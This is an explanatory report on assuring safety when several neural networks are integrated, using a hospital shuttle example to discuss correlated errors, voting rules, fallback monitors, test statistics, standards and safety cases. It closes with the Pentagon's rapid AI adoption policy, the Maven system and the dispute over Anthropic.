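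*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The models are older, and part of the correlation comes from the events themselves, since a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

The evidence is similar for models that work with images, as the shuttle's do. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 models on questions about photographs. The models came from eight families, each with a common design and training history. The correlation between their errors was 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. At 0.53, two models that are each wrong on 20 percent of questions would both be wrong on about 12 percent, compared with 4 percent if their errors were independent. Bugaud estimated that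 the 17 models were worth about three independent voters. A weighted vote scored 86.7 percent, and the best single model scored 86.3 percent. On 2.5 percent of the questions, the best model was right and the majority was wrong.

Training data are an obvious cause of shared errors. Developers in different companies often start from the same public image collections, with the same gaps and labelling mistakes. A network that has rarely encountered wheelchairs will be poor at recognising them, whoever trained it. Similar designs also make shared errors more likely. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that when various models were trained on the same data, their errors were all positively correlated, most strongly where the designs were alike.

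Using different designs doesn't remove the problem, because some inputs are hard for any network. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) tested ten network designs on images that record many narrow bands of colour. Of the pixels that at least one design misclassified, 30 percent were misclassified by seven or more. In one run, all ten designs misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, almost all from two classes. Similarly hard cases probably occur on hospital paths, such as a person in dark clothes at dusk, half hidden by a parked van.

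None of these studies measured r for two commercial pedestrian detectors, so the 0.3 in the example is an assumption. The shuttle company could check it by running both detectors on images of 1,000 different people from its own site. Each detector should miss about ten. Independent detectors would share 0.1 misses on average, and detectors with r = 0.3 would share three. Two or three shared misses would be strong evidence of correlation. No shared misses would be encouraging, but that would still happen about 5 percent of the time at r = 0.3.

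A test of this size can expose a bad pair of detectors, but it can't prove that detectors fail independently. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the failure rates that life-critical systems need.

### Voting rules for detectors

A system with two or more networks needs a rule to combine their outputs into one decision. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) describes three common rules for object detectors. The software groups boxes that have the same label and overlap enough, then counts how many networks contributed to each group. The affirmative rule keeps every group, the consensus rule keeps groups that at least half of the networks support, and the unanimous rule keeps only groups that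 all of them support.

Suppose there are three detectors. Each misses 1 percent of people, and each wrongly places a box on a given empty spot in 1 percent of images. If all these errors were independent, the rules would compare like this:

| Rule | Person missed | False box on the empty spot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affirmative (any one) | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Consensus (at least two) | 0.03% | 0.03% |
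| Unanimous (all three) | 3% | 0.0001% |

The choice of rule strongly affects which errors remain. For a slow shuttle, missing a person is far worse than braking for nothing, so the affirmative rule suits it. Its 0.0001 percent is also the least trustworthy number in the table, because it assumes that all three networks are independent. With only two detectors, the consensus rule is the same as the affirmative rule, because one detector is half of the total.

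No voting rule can recover an object that every network missed. Nagao and Machida use this to work out the best and worst results voting can achieve before anyone has chosen a rule. In one of their examples, an image shows a person, a bike and a dog. Both detectors find the person, only one finds the bike, and neither finds the dog. The best possible rule gets two of the three objects right and the worst gets one. If these two limits are close together, the extra network adds little. If the upper limit is too low, the integrator needs a different network or sensor, because tuning the vote can't raise that limit.

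A system can also weight the networks' votes. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) combined three image networks of different designs and compared simple majority voting with schemes that give some networks more influence or add up the networks' confidence scores. The combined system was more robust than single networks to images manipulated to cause errors, particularly with the weighted schemes. But adding up scores only makes sense if they mean the same thing for each network, which is often not the case for unrelated networks.

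### Disagreement alarms and refusals

Two networks that disagree can't produce a majority, but their disagreement is still a useful warning. Knight and Leveson describe two systems from the 1980s that relied on this kind of warning. Two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings of the Airbus A310. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount for a set time, the system disconnected and backup procedures took over. The Swedish railways ran two programs for signal control around Gothenburg, and if the results differed, the signals turned red.

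The alarm goes off only when the networks disagree. With p = 0.01 and r = 0.3, exactly one of the shuttle's two detectors misses a person in about 1.4 percent of cases, and the alarm goes off. Both miss the person in another 0.31 percent, and the alarm stays off. If the detectors were independent, the alarm would go off in about 2 percent of cases, and both would miss the person in only 0.01 percent. The correlated pair triggers fewer alarms but has 31 times as many joint misses, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the detectors are right.

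Networks that make different errors still trigger the alarm because they disagree, so the dangerous cases are those where they make the same error. For this reason, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts how often two models give the same wrong answer, as well as how often both are wrong. Two detectors that both miss a person always give the same wrong answer, that the path is empty.

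What the system should do when its networks disagree depends on whether it can safely do without an answer. Mark Joseph, one of the critics, argued that a group of programs has failed only if it produces a wrong result, which it won't do if its members visibly disagree. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no result when it needs one has also failed. Joseph's definition suits a train, which can wait at a red signal, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so it needs a fallback.

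The shuttle can usually slow down or stop when its networks disagree. But if they disagree on 1.4 percent of images when a person is in view, at five images a second, they will disagree about every 14 seconds, assuming the errors are spread evenly. Stopping each time would make the service useless, and sudden braking is risky for standing passengers. The engineers could wait to see whether the disagreement lasts, as the A310 does, but the shuttle travels 5.6 metres in one second at 20 kilometres per hour. A better compromise is to brake gently at once, then fully if the disagreement continues. Handing the decision to a person is a poor plan unless that person is already paying attention, as the Uber crash showed.

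A system of several networks can also be built to give no answer in some cases. In *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, Aldomà, Brando and colleagues built such a system for German road signs in 2024. One network proposes an answer, and a second network, trained to judge the first, estimates whether it is right. If the estimate is 0.9 or lower, the image goes to another network that specialises in the images the first pair rejected. If no network is trusted with the image, the system gives no answer, and an outside safety function must handle the image.

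On 12,630 test images, a single network was right 62.5 percent of the time and wrong 37.5 percent. The full system was right on 64.1 percent, wrong on 7.9 percent and declined to answer on 28 percent. The networks were deliberately small, so the low accuracy doesn't represent current systems. The main benefit was that most of the errors became refusals. This helps if the car can slow down when it can't read a sign, but a car that can't read 28 percent of signs would slow down often. The researchers also trained each network on the weaknesses of the earlier ones, which integrators can't do with licensed networks whose parameters they can't change.

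### A monitor and a simple fallback

Another approach is to assume that the neural network will sometimes be wrong and to limit the damage. The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, has three parts. A high-performance controller, which need not be proven safe, normally runs the system. A simple controller can bring the system to a safe state. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the situation becomes unrecoverable.

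Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, applied this to neural networks controlling two machines, a pendulum that a motor keeps upright and a small wheeled rover. For the pendulum, they calculated the range of positions and speeds from which the simple controller could still recover, and the monitor switched control before the pendulum left that range. For the rover, the monitor used limits such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance to obstacles. Both the monitor and the simple controller ran on an isolated part of the computer, so a slow or crashed neural network couldn't delay them. The researchers report that the fallback prevented faults caused by the neural networks on both machines. Tests on two laboratory machines are limited evidence that the method would keep a vehicle safe among patients and visitors.

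For the shuttle, the monitor could be a laser scanner that measures distances, combined with a rule a few lines long. At 20 kilometres per hour, with half a second of delay and moderate braking, the shuttle needs about 8 metres to stop. It brakes if anything solid is in its path within that distance, whatever the networks have reported. An inspector can read the rule, and a tester can check it with a cardboard figure. Uber's test car had a comparable safeguard in Volvo's braking system, but Uber had switched it off.

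The monitor can even be worse than a second detector and still give more protection. If the two parts have different failure probabilities, p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes:

P(both fail) = p₁ × p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the scanner rule fails 5 percent of the time, five times as often as the detector, but its failures have a correlation of only 0.02 with the detector's because the scanner doesn't depend on lighting or training images. The probability that both fail is then 0.0009, less than a third of the 0.0031 for two detectors with r = 0.3. These numbers are invented, and heavy rain could impair both the camera and the scanner, but the example shows why adding a different kind of part can reduce joint failures more than adding a more reliable part of the same kind.

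Simple rules have drawbacks too. The scanner rule makes the car brake for a plastic bag, and it can't predict that a child will run out from behind an ambulance. It is also harder to use at high speed. A car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour needs around 80 metres to stop, and a rule that made it brake for any object within 80 metres ahead would be triggered by parked cars on every bend. A monitor that uses a neural network to avoid such false alarms may make some of the same errors as the network it checks.

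### When a second network is worth adding

A second network helps most when it uses a different sensor or was trained on different examples, when it is about as accurate as the first, and when the system can respond safely if the two disagree. A camera detector and a laser detector from one supplier may well be a better pair than two camera detectors from rival companies that were first trained on the same public images. The supplier's name is a poor guide to diversity, and only testing the networks on the same inputs shows how often they fail together.

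Using three suppliers for the shuttle's original three networks does not make the system safer, because each network does a different job and its output can't be checked against another's. When networks run in a chain, an extra supplier adds another possible source of error without adding a check on the existing networks.

Adding a second detector protects only the first step, because both detectors still send their boxes to one classifier and one path predictor. It also changes the path predictor's input, so the company would have to measure that network's accuracy again on the merged boxes. With six weeks left for testing, the laser scanner and its braking rule are probably the better choice.

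## Why is testing each network separately not enough?

With the laser scanner's braking rule added, the hospital shuttle has four components: the detector, the classifier, the path predictor and the rule. Suppose three versions of each are available. Twelve component tests would cover every version, but the versions can be combined into 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 configurations. A fourth version of the detector would add one component test and 27 configurations.

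If the system-level test takes two days per configuration, testing all 81 would take 162 days, and the company has six weeks. Pairwise testing would take 18 days, because nine well-chosen configurations are enough to put every version of each component together with every version of every other component at least once. This finds faults that depend on two particular versions but can miss faults that depend on three, which are possible here because the shuttle's chain has three networks. The company will do better to choose one configuration early and spend the six weeks testing it, since configurations that are never installed need no tests.

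### What component tests leave out

Lou, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, interviewed developers at ten driving companies and surveyed 100 other practitioners. To test a network on its own, the developers cut short clips from recorded drives, label them by hand and score the network's outputs, for example by how well its boxes overlap the true outlines. For tests on real roads, the measures that survey participants mentioned most were whether the system copes with unfamiliar places (78 percent), passenger experience (63 percent), robustness to noise and interference (53 percent) and delay (49 percent). These depend on the whole vehicle. For example, one interviewee didn't want the car to brake too often in dense traffic, and no single network determines how often it brakes.

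A good component test can cover some of this. Two interviewees checked whether their lane detector gave consistent results from one video frame to the next. A similar check on Uber's classifier would have shown that its labels kept switching. But supplier B has little reason to run one, because it doesn't know how the shuttle's code uses its labels.

Tests on clips can also miss faults. Cameras and laser scanners record at different rates, so engineers align the data by time before using it in a test. These tests won't show whether the shuttle's own code aligns the data badly.

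A simulator can run the whole chain, and 87 percent of the survey participants used one. But a simulator usually has no hardware delays, so it reveals little about how networks compete for a processor. It also contains only the situations that someone thought of. One team found out on Californian highways that its system had trouble with lane lines at sunset, which its planned scenarios hadn't covered. The survey by Tang and colleagues treats the gap between simulated and real driving as a separate research problem.

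### How much a failure-free test proves

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). When λ is 3/n, this chance is e^(−3), or about 5 percent, and when λ is higher, the chance is lower. After n hours without a failure, testers can therefore put the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

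To show a failure rate below one per million hours, a team needs about three million failure-free hours. A thousand copies running for 30 days, the period the Pentagon set for adopting new AI models, give 720,000 hours. If none of them fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.2 per million hours, and the copies would have to run for 125 days in total to reach the target. A single failure raises the requirement from 3 million hours to about 4.7 million.

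The shuttle company has one vehicle. If it runs 12 hours a day for six weeks, it collects 504 hours. If no dangerous failure occurs in that time, the upper bound on the failure rate is one per 168 hours, or one every 14 days of service. At 12 hours a day, the shuttle would need about 685 years to reach three million hours.

Lou and colleagues give a similar figure for cars, reasoning that showing a rate of one catastrophic failure per 10 million hours takes at least 10 million test hours, or about 1,141 vehicle-years. But a system that fails once per 10 million hours on average would still have a 37 percent chance of completing that test without failing, and the rule of three requires three times as many hours. Real tests are much shorter. Only 8 percent of the participants had driven more than 100,000 kilometres on roads. At 50 kilometres per hour, that distance takes 2,000 hours, which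 is enough to show at best that the system fails less than once in about 670 hours.

Simulation is of limited help. Some simulators run ten times faster than real time, but one interviewee's team found even a fivefold speed-up too slow for its goal of 20,000 kilometres. Renting more computers would solve the speed problem, but it wouldn't make the simulated pedestrians behave like the ones at the hospital.

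The rule of three also depends on conditions that schedule pressure tends to break. The test hours have to resemble real use, so running a thousand copies in July provides little evidence about how the system handles ice. Someone has to notice every failure, which is hard if a near miss leaves no trace. The configuration also has to stay the same, so if the company updates the detector after 15 days, it has two 15-day tests rather than one 30-day test.

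Counting encounters is often more useful than counting hours, because most hours on an empty path test nothing. By the same rule, if the shuttle handles n pedestrian encounters without an error, the upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n per encounter.

### When old evidence still counts

No team can start from zero after every change, and doing so would discourage repairs. Test hours from two configurations may be added together only if the change can't have affected any of the ways in which the system fails. That is a strong condition, and neural networks make it hard to meet. But some evidence survives most changes, as these cases from the shuttle show:

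| Change | Evidence that still counts | Tests to repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New seat counter on the shared processor | Accuracy of the driving networks | Timing of the whole chain under load |
| New version of the detector | Brake tests and tests of the scanner rule | Everything that uses the boxes, then the whole shuttle |
| Same networks on a different processor | Checks of the training data | Accuracy and speed on the new processor, then the whole shuttle |
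| Same shuttle at a second hospital | Timing and braking | Accuracy at the new site, then the whole shuttle |

The third case is easy to overlook because nobody has retrained anything. Engineers often compress a network to fit a vehicle's computer, and the compressed version can give different answers. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024), Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues say a fundamental requirement is that a network's performance guarantees still hold after this step.

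Recordings make the comparison easier. A network that no longer learns always gives the same output for the same input, as Pai (2025) notes in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. The shuttle company can therefore replay its 504 hours of images through the old and new detectors and compare the boxes. Identical boxes give the rest of the chain the same input as before, so an engineer only has to examine the images where the boxes differ. A small difference rate is reassuring only about those 504 hours, and the recorded images don't change in response to braking.

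All this requires control over updates. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that updates by outside suppliers undermine the assumption that developers can freeze a system once they have assured it. This is a good reason to insist on networks that run on board the shuttle.

### What auditors check

Davis and colleagues cite the 737 MAX crashes as a warning. They looked for published audits of AI that examine how the parts of a system fit together. In November 2024 they searched six databases, added some documents of their own, and got 4,259 results. After removing duplicates and screening the rest, they kept 58. Of these, 65.5 percent proposed an audit method rather than applying an existing one.

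The reviewers examined 58 documents that they had already selected for their interest in integration, and found three qualities that specifically concern it. Compatibility, which means that the connections between parts work (for example, that the software versions match), appeared in six documents (10.3 percent). Completeness, which means that a process has all the pieces it needs, appeared in five (8.6 percent). Oversight, which means that someone clearly has the authority to decide, appeared in four (6.9 percent). Technical performance appeared in 69 percent of the documents, and it usually meant the performance of the model. One audit was described as assessing systems that recognise skin cancer, but it reported only model-level measures such as sensitivity.

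The review also cites Rismani and colleagues' count of measures for responsible AI. More than 57.3 percent target the model, and 3 percent target the full system.

Aviation has had integration audits since the 1960s. According to Davis and colleagues, the auditors are independent, follow a standard, and test at the level where the fault would occur, so a system-level fault needs a system-level test. Most of the 58 documents lack the independence and the standard. Fewer than 5 percent refer to an established standard, and only about a quarter involve outside vendors, whose products the integrator often knows least about. In an audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, for example, neither the company nor the auditors could fully examine some suppliers' data and models.

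The review is better evidence about research than about industry. It excluded technical standards and non-English documents, and academic databases rarely contain carmakers' internal test reports. Only three of the 58 documents concern transport. The review shows that an integrator who searches the literature for a tried and tested method will find little, which is a bigger problem for a small shuttle company than for Airbus.

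### Aviation

Aircraft engineers first judge how bad the consequences would be for each way a function could fail, then set an upper limit on the probability of that failure. A minor failure, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, is allowed about once in 1,000 flight hours. They divide this limit among the hardware parts but not the software, because the established guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software. Instead, they require a stricter development process for software whose failure would have worse consequences.

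This arrangement suits neural networks poorly, because they make errors even when everyone follows the process. Pai, who works for a contractor at NASA's Ames Research Center, notes that current guidance doesn't explain how to turn the limit for the aircraft into a requirement for the network. In his example, a network looks for "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis, and the system warns the crew if they are heading into a closed area. The share of the limit for missed signs is 4 in 10,000 flights, or 2 in 10,000 per sign, because a flight passes two such signs on average. The network gets 12 images in which to find a sign, and other code confirms the sign if the network detects it in enough of them.

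Suppose the code requires detections in at least six of a sign's 12 images (an invented threshold). If a network misses the sign in 10 percent of images and its misses are independent, the system will fail on about 5 signs in 100,000, well within the limit. Another network might detect nine out of ten signs in every image but miss the tenth in all 12 because the sun is behind it. This network also misses the sign in 10 percent of images, but the system now fails on one sign in ten, 500 times the limit. Both networks would get the same score on an accuracy test that uses single images.

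The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which oversees civil aviation safety in the EU, has done much of the public work on this problem. The CoDANN II report came out of a joint project with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight software. Aircraft developers traditionally follow a V-shaped process, in which they divide the requirements down to individual parts and then test the parts, the subsystems and the whole on the way back up. EASA and Daedalean turned the V into a W, with an extra loop in the middle for data and training. The same network then goes through three separate checks:

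1. Engineers test the trained network on data they kept out of training.
2. They install it on the aircraft's computer and check its speed, memory use and accuracy again.
3. They test the subsystem that contains it against the original requirements.

A supplier's brochure corresponds to the first check. The report has no regulatory force. Its worked example is one company's system for spotting other aircraft, so it offers little specific help to an integrator with networks from three suppliers.

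EASA is still developing binding rules for AI. A paper it submitted to the UN's aviation agency sorts AI into three levels: assistance (Level 1), cooperation with people (Level 2), and advanced automation with little or no human intervention (Level 3). EASA published its first proposed regulations in November 2025, for systems that assist people or work with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that in September EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Level 3, the closest equivalent of a driverless shuttle, so far appears only in a draft concept paper from June 2026.

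The industry is writing its own standard in parallel. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked since 2019 on guidelines for aircraft systems that contain machine learning. In August 2025 it was aiming to publish them in June 2026, according to its slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

### Road vehicles and the main standards

Road vehicles have no single equivalent of an aircraft certificate, and developers combine several standards. The table compares these with the two main aviation standards.

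| Standard | Subject | What it requires of integration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARP4754B | Aircraft systems | Tests of the joined system against requirements for the whole |
| DO-178C | Aircraft software | Tests on the computer that will run the software |
| ISO 26262 | Faults in a car's electronics and software | Tests of software with hardware, of the complete system and of the vehicle |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards in a car with no fault, such as a missed pedestrian | Tests of the integrated system in known dangerous situations, and a search for unknown ones |
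| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | An argument that connects the AI component's properties to the vehicle's safety requirements |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products | A safety case for the whole product |

All six deal with integration in some form, so a developer who follows them can't stop at component tests. ISO 26262 has a category for parts that a supplier develops without knowing the final vehicle. The supplier writes down its assumptions about how the part will be used, and the integrator has to check that they hold. Supplier A would have to state that its detector is meant for footage from a dashboard camera on a motorway, and the shuttle company would see at once that this doesn't describe a hospital path. A network from a public model collection rarely comes with a list of such assumptions.

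Standards are less helpful for deciding how much testing is enough. According to the National Academies, nobody knows how to specify formally what "there is a car in this image" means, and mathematical checks don't scale to large networks, so developers have to rely on testing. Developers can follow every step of a standard and still have only 504 hours for testing.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Nuclear plants, railways and aircraft have long had them. Lee and colleagues describe the usual structure, in which a claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence consists of facts such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Developers divide the main claim into smaller ones until evidence supports each one.

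The shuttle's main claim could be that it is acceptably safe to carry patients between two buildings in dry daylight at up to 8 kilometres per hour, with an attendant on board. Part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The shuttle stops before it hits a solid object | The scanner rule brakes whatever the networks report | Track tests with figures of different heights; measured stopping distances |
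| The networks find people early enough for gentle braking | Errors in the whole chain are rare on this route | System-level test of the final configuration on the hospital's paths |
| The shuttle stays within its limits | Simple devices enforce them | Tests of the speed limiter, clock and rain sensor |
| The evidence applies to the installed software | Nobody has changed the configuration since the tests | Signed list of versions and settings |

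Writing down the safety case exposes weak points in its argument. Supplier A's 99 percent accuracy on its own data doesn't support any of the case's claims by itself. Without a safety case, a slide presenting the same figure as evidence of safety could easily convince a manager.

UL 4600 calls for a safety case that covers the design decisions, risk assessments, tests and protective measures, and that changes with the product. Writing it takes work, but it shows which tests the safety argument needs, so a team with six weeks can drop the others.

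The main objection to safety cases is that their writers usually want the system to be approved, so they look for evidence in its favour. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A fixed opening date increases this risk, but a reviewer from outside the project reduces it if they have the authority to reject the case.

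Lee and colleagues argue that traditional safety cases depend on stable systems with known ways of failing, while developers of large AI models discover many abilities and faults only after training. They propose templates for claims, arguments and evidence that developers update as a system changes. Their worked example is a government system for evaluating tenders, so nobody yet knows how well the templates suit a vehicle. The shuttle's networks are narrower than large AI models and don't change between updates, so a conventional safety case is more realistic for them than for a chatbot.

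### What a team can still do before a fixed date

Six weeks is too short to show that the shuttle is safe enough to run at full speed in all weather without an attendant. The company can use the time to find the worst faults, and it can open with a service that needs less proof of safety.

Regression tests, which the team repeats after every change to check that nothing has stopped working, are the quickest to set up. The company saves recordings of ordinary trips and of every mistake, replays them through each new version, and compares the boxes, labels and forecasts as well as the final braking decision. In Lou and colleagues' survey, 55 percent of participants saw replaying real recordings in a simulator as a benefit. Programmers will eventually tune the software to pass the recordings they see every day, so the company should keep some back for final testing.

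The company can also test the system without letting it control the shuttle. An employee drives normally while the software, disconnected from the brakes, uses live camera images to calculate when it would brake. Engineers then review every case where the two disagreed. In three weeks of 12-hour days, the shuttle would collect about 250 hours of driving and, with ten pedestrians an hour, 2,500 encounters. If the software would have reacted correctly every time, its error rate is probably below 0.12 percent, or about one in 830 encounters. The same log would show how often it would have braked unnecessarily.

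In this arrangement a person drives, whereas in Uber's the software drove and a person watched. A person who is driving is much more likely to be looking at the road. But the software's decisions have no effect, so the test can't reveal problems such as the braking loop that the dipping camera causes. An attentive driver also slows down early, so the software rarely faces an emergency. The software therefore has to drive some trips on a closed course afterward.

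Narrower operating limits help more than any extra test that fits into six weeks. At 8 kilometres per hour instead of 20, the shuttle needs about 2 metres to stop instead of 8. If the company also rules out darkness and rain, all of its test hours go to the remaining conditions. The shuttle also needs a way to enforce these limits. The National Academies warn that a detector that checks whether a system is within its limits will make mistakes if it relies on machine learning, so the shuttle can use a clock, a rain sensor and a map of the permitted path instead.

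The company should also write down what counts as passing before the first result arrives. Suppose a test has a 20 percent chance of passing a shuttle that isn't good enough. If the team can adjust a few settings and try again, and the changes make no real difference, the chance of at least one pass in five attempts is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent. To avoid this, the release criteria should specify which configuration is tested, how many hours and encounters are required, which failures are disqualifying, what happens after a change, and who can refuse to open. The last item gives testers back some of the authority that, according to the interview study of Swedish testers, they may lack in teams that ship in short cycles.

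Then the company can expand in steps, a practice called staged release. Suppose a product that sells in large numbers has a fault that causes a failure once in 1,000 hours. If the manufacturer switches on a thousand copies at once, it can expect 168 failures in the first week. If it starts with ten copies, it can expect one or two, and it has an 81 percent chance of seeing at least one in that week, before it switches on the rest. For the single shuttle, the steps would be longer hours, higher speed and finally no attendant, each with its own criteria.

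The release criteria should also include a plan for failure. If the shuttle doesn't meet the criteria in week six, the hospital can still open its service on the promised date with an employee driving, while the software keeps logging hours without controlling the brakes.

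## What happened when the Pentagon set a 30-day limit for adopting new AI models?

In January 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, set a target of being able to deploy the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their release. That makes it hard to choose one configuration early and keep it, which is the best approach for the hospital shuttle company. Seven weeks later, one day before a war began, the department also ordered the removal of the main language model from a system that helps choose bombing targets. This is one of the closest public examples of an integrator swapping networks from unrelated suppliers in a critical system under a deadline, although most of the technical details are secret or unpublished.

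### The wording of the 30-day rule

The Department of War (2026) set out the target in a six-page strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January. He directed the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which ran the department's AI programmes, to agree with suppliers on a "delivery and integration cadence" that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". He also made this a "primary procurement criterion" for future model purchases.

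Read strictly, the rule requires the CDAO to make adoption within 30 days possible, but it doesn't oblige every unit to switch to each new model by then. It sets no penalty for being late and no minimum amount of testing during the 30 days. It also doesn't distinguish between a model that fills in travel forms and one that helps pick targets.

The passage on testing could matter more than the deadline. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with data sharing, contracting and hiring. He set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with "authority to waive non-statutory requirements", meaning any rule that Congress has not written into law. He also wanted the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is how well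 a model's behaviour matches what people intend. In a speech covered in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he described such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". It is unclear whether the board has waived any tests, and there seems to be no public list of its decisions.

Suppose four suppliers each release a new model every two months (invented figures). The department then has a new model to deploy every 15 days on average. If a system-level test takes 20 days and one team runs all of them, the 24 releases in a year need 480 days of testing. Unless the department hires a second team or, as the wording allows, skips some releases, it has to test less.

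Hegseth also told programme managers to require modular designs, with interfaces and documentation good enough for another company to replace a component without the main contractor's help. This makes sense for anyone who expects to change suppliers. But a new model that fits the documented interface can still cause errors in the component that uses its output, as the shuttle's detector did in its path predictor.

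### The June memorandum

On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the intelligence agencies as well as the military. He ordered them to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay" and gave them 120 days, until 3 October, to change their purchasing to allow "rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors".

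The target of deploying new AI models within a month comes from the January strategy. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a commentary for the website War on the Rocks, mistakenly attribute it to the memorandum. The memorandum's only 30-day period is for reporting exceptions when an agency keeps a supplier that it should have dropped.

Trump's text is stricter about testing than Hegseth's. It requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification to ensure that systems are reliable and work together. It gave senior defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard test methods and called for an AI test range. It also requires that no company be able to disable or materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule is valuable to an integrator because it prevents suppliers from invalidating earlier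 tests by quietly changing a model.

Two former officials commented on the memorandum in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, reads it as requiring both speed and safeguards, and adds that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it". Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, finds more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than the rhetoric suggests, but he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry the memorandum out. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum doesn't name an office responsible for assurance or direct any money to it. They are partly right, since the test range depends on Congress providing the funds, but the memorandum does name the officials who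 must produce the test methods.

### Maven and the Iran campaign

The Maven Smart System is a software platform that combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps for commanders and analysts. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 with Google as its main partner. Google withdrew a year later after thousands of its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over.

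It is unclear who owns Maven. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that the government owns the platform and Palantir developed it. Toh and Mullins (2026), in a commentary, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, write that Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. Ownership matters because the owner probably makes the final decisions about which components the platform includes and how anyone may test them.

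Maven has spread quickly. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the department's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier data analysis systems. In October the Marine Corps announced a Maven licence for all its commands, after about 5,500 Marines used it in a single month that summer. Officials told Terrill's outlet, Military Times, that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day.

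The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Defence officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. Kane and Chaudhry, citing the *Washington Post*, write that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Pentagon data they cite, the campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

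The most specific account of Claude's role comes from an October BBC report, which the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline republished as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. According to the BBC's sources, analysts used Maven to find and organise satellite images and drone footage. The data then went into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Officials also often used the technology to write one-page briefs that went up the chain of command.

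A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that pace does not show whether the review was careful, because people can check targets in parallel. Spending half an hour of one analyst's time on each proposal would take 500 hours, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts, which a large military headquarters could supply. Judging the review would require knowing how many proposals the analysts rejected and how many of the accepted ones turned out to be wrong, and neither Terrill nor the BBC gives those figures.

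### Why the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal

Anthropic had been the first company with an advanced model on the government's classified networks. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", in line with Hegseth's order in the January strategy to put "any lawful use" language in AI contracts. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

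Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argued that federal law and department policy already barred both uses and said people have to trust the military to some extent, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The same report says OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to "lawful" use without such exceptions, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's limits.

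Hegseth announced on 27 February that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that normally applies to firms tied to hostile countries, and gave the department six months to stop using the company's products. Axios's *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) cited a source who said Michael was on the phone offering the company a deal as Hegseth posted the news. According to the source, the deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing. Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the formal notice, "effective immediately", followed on 5 March.

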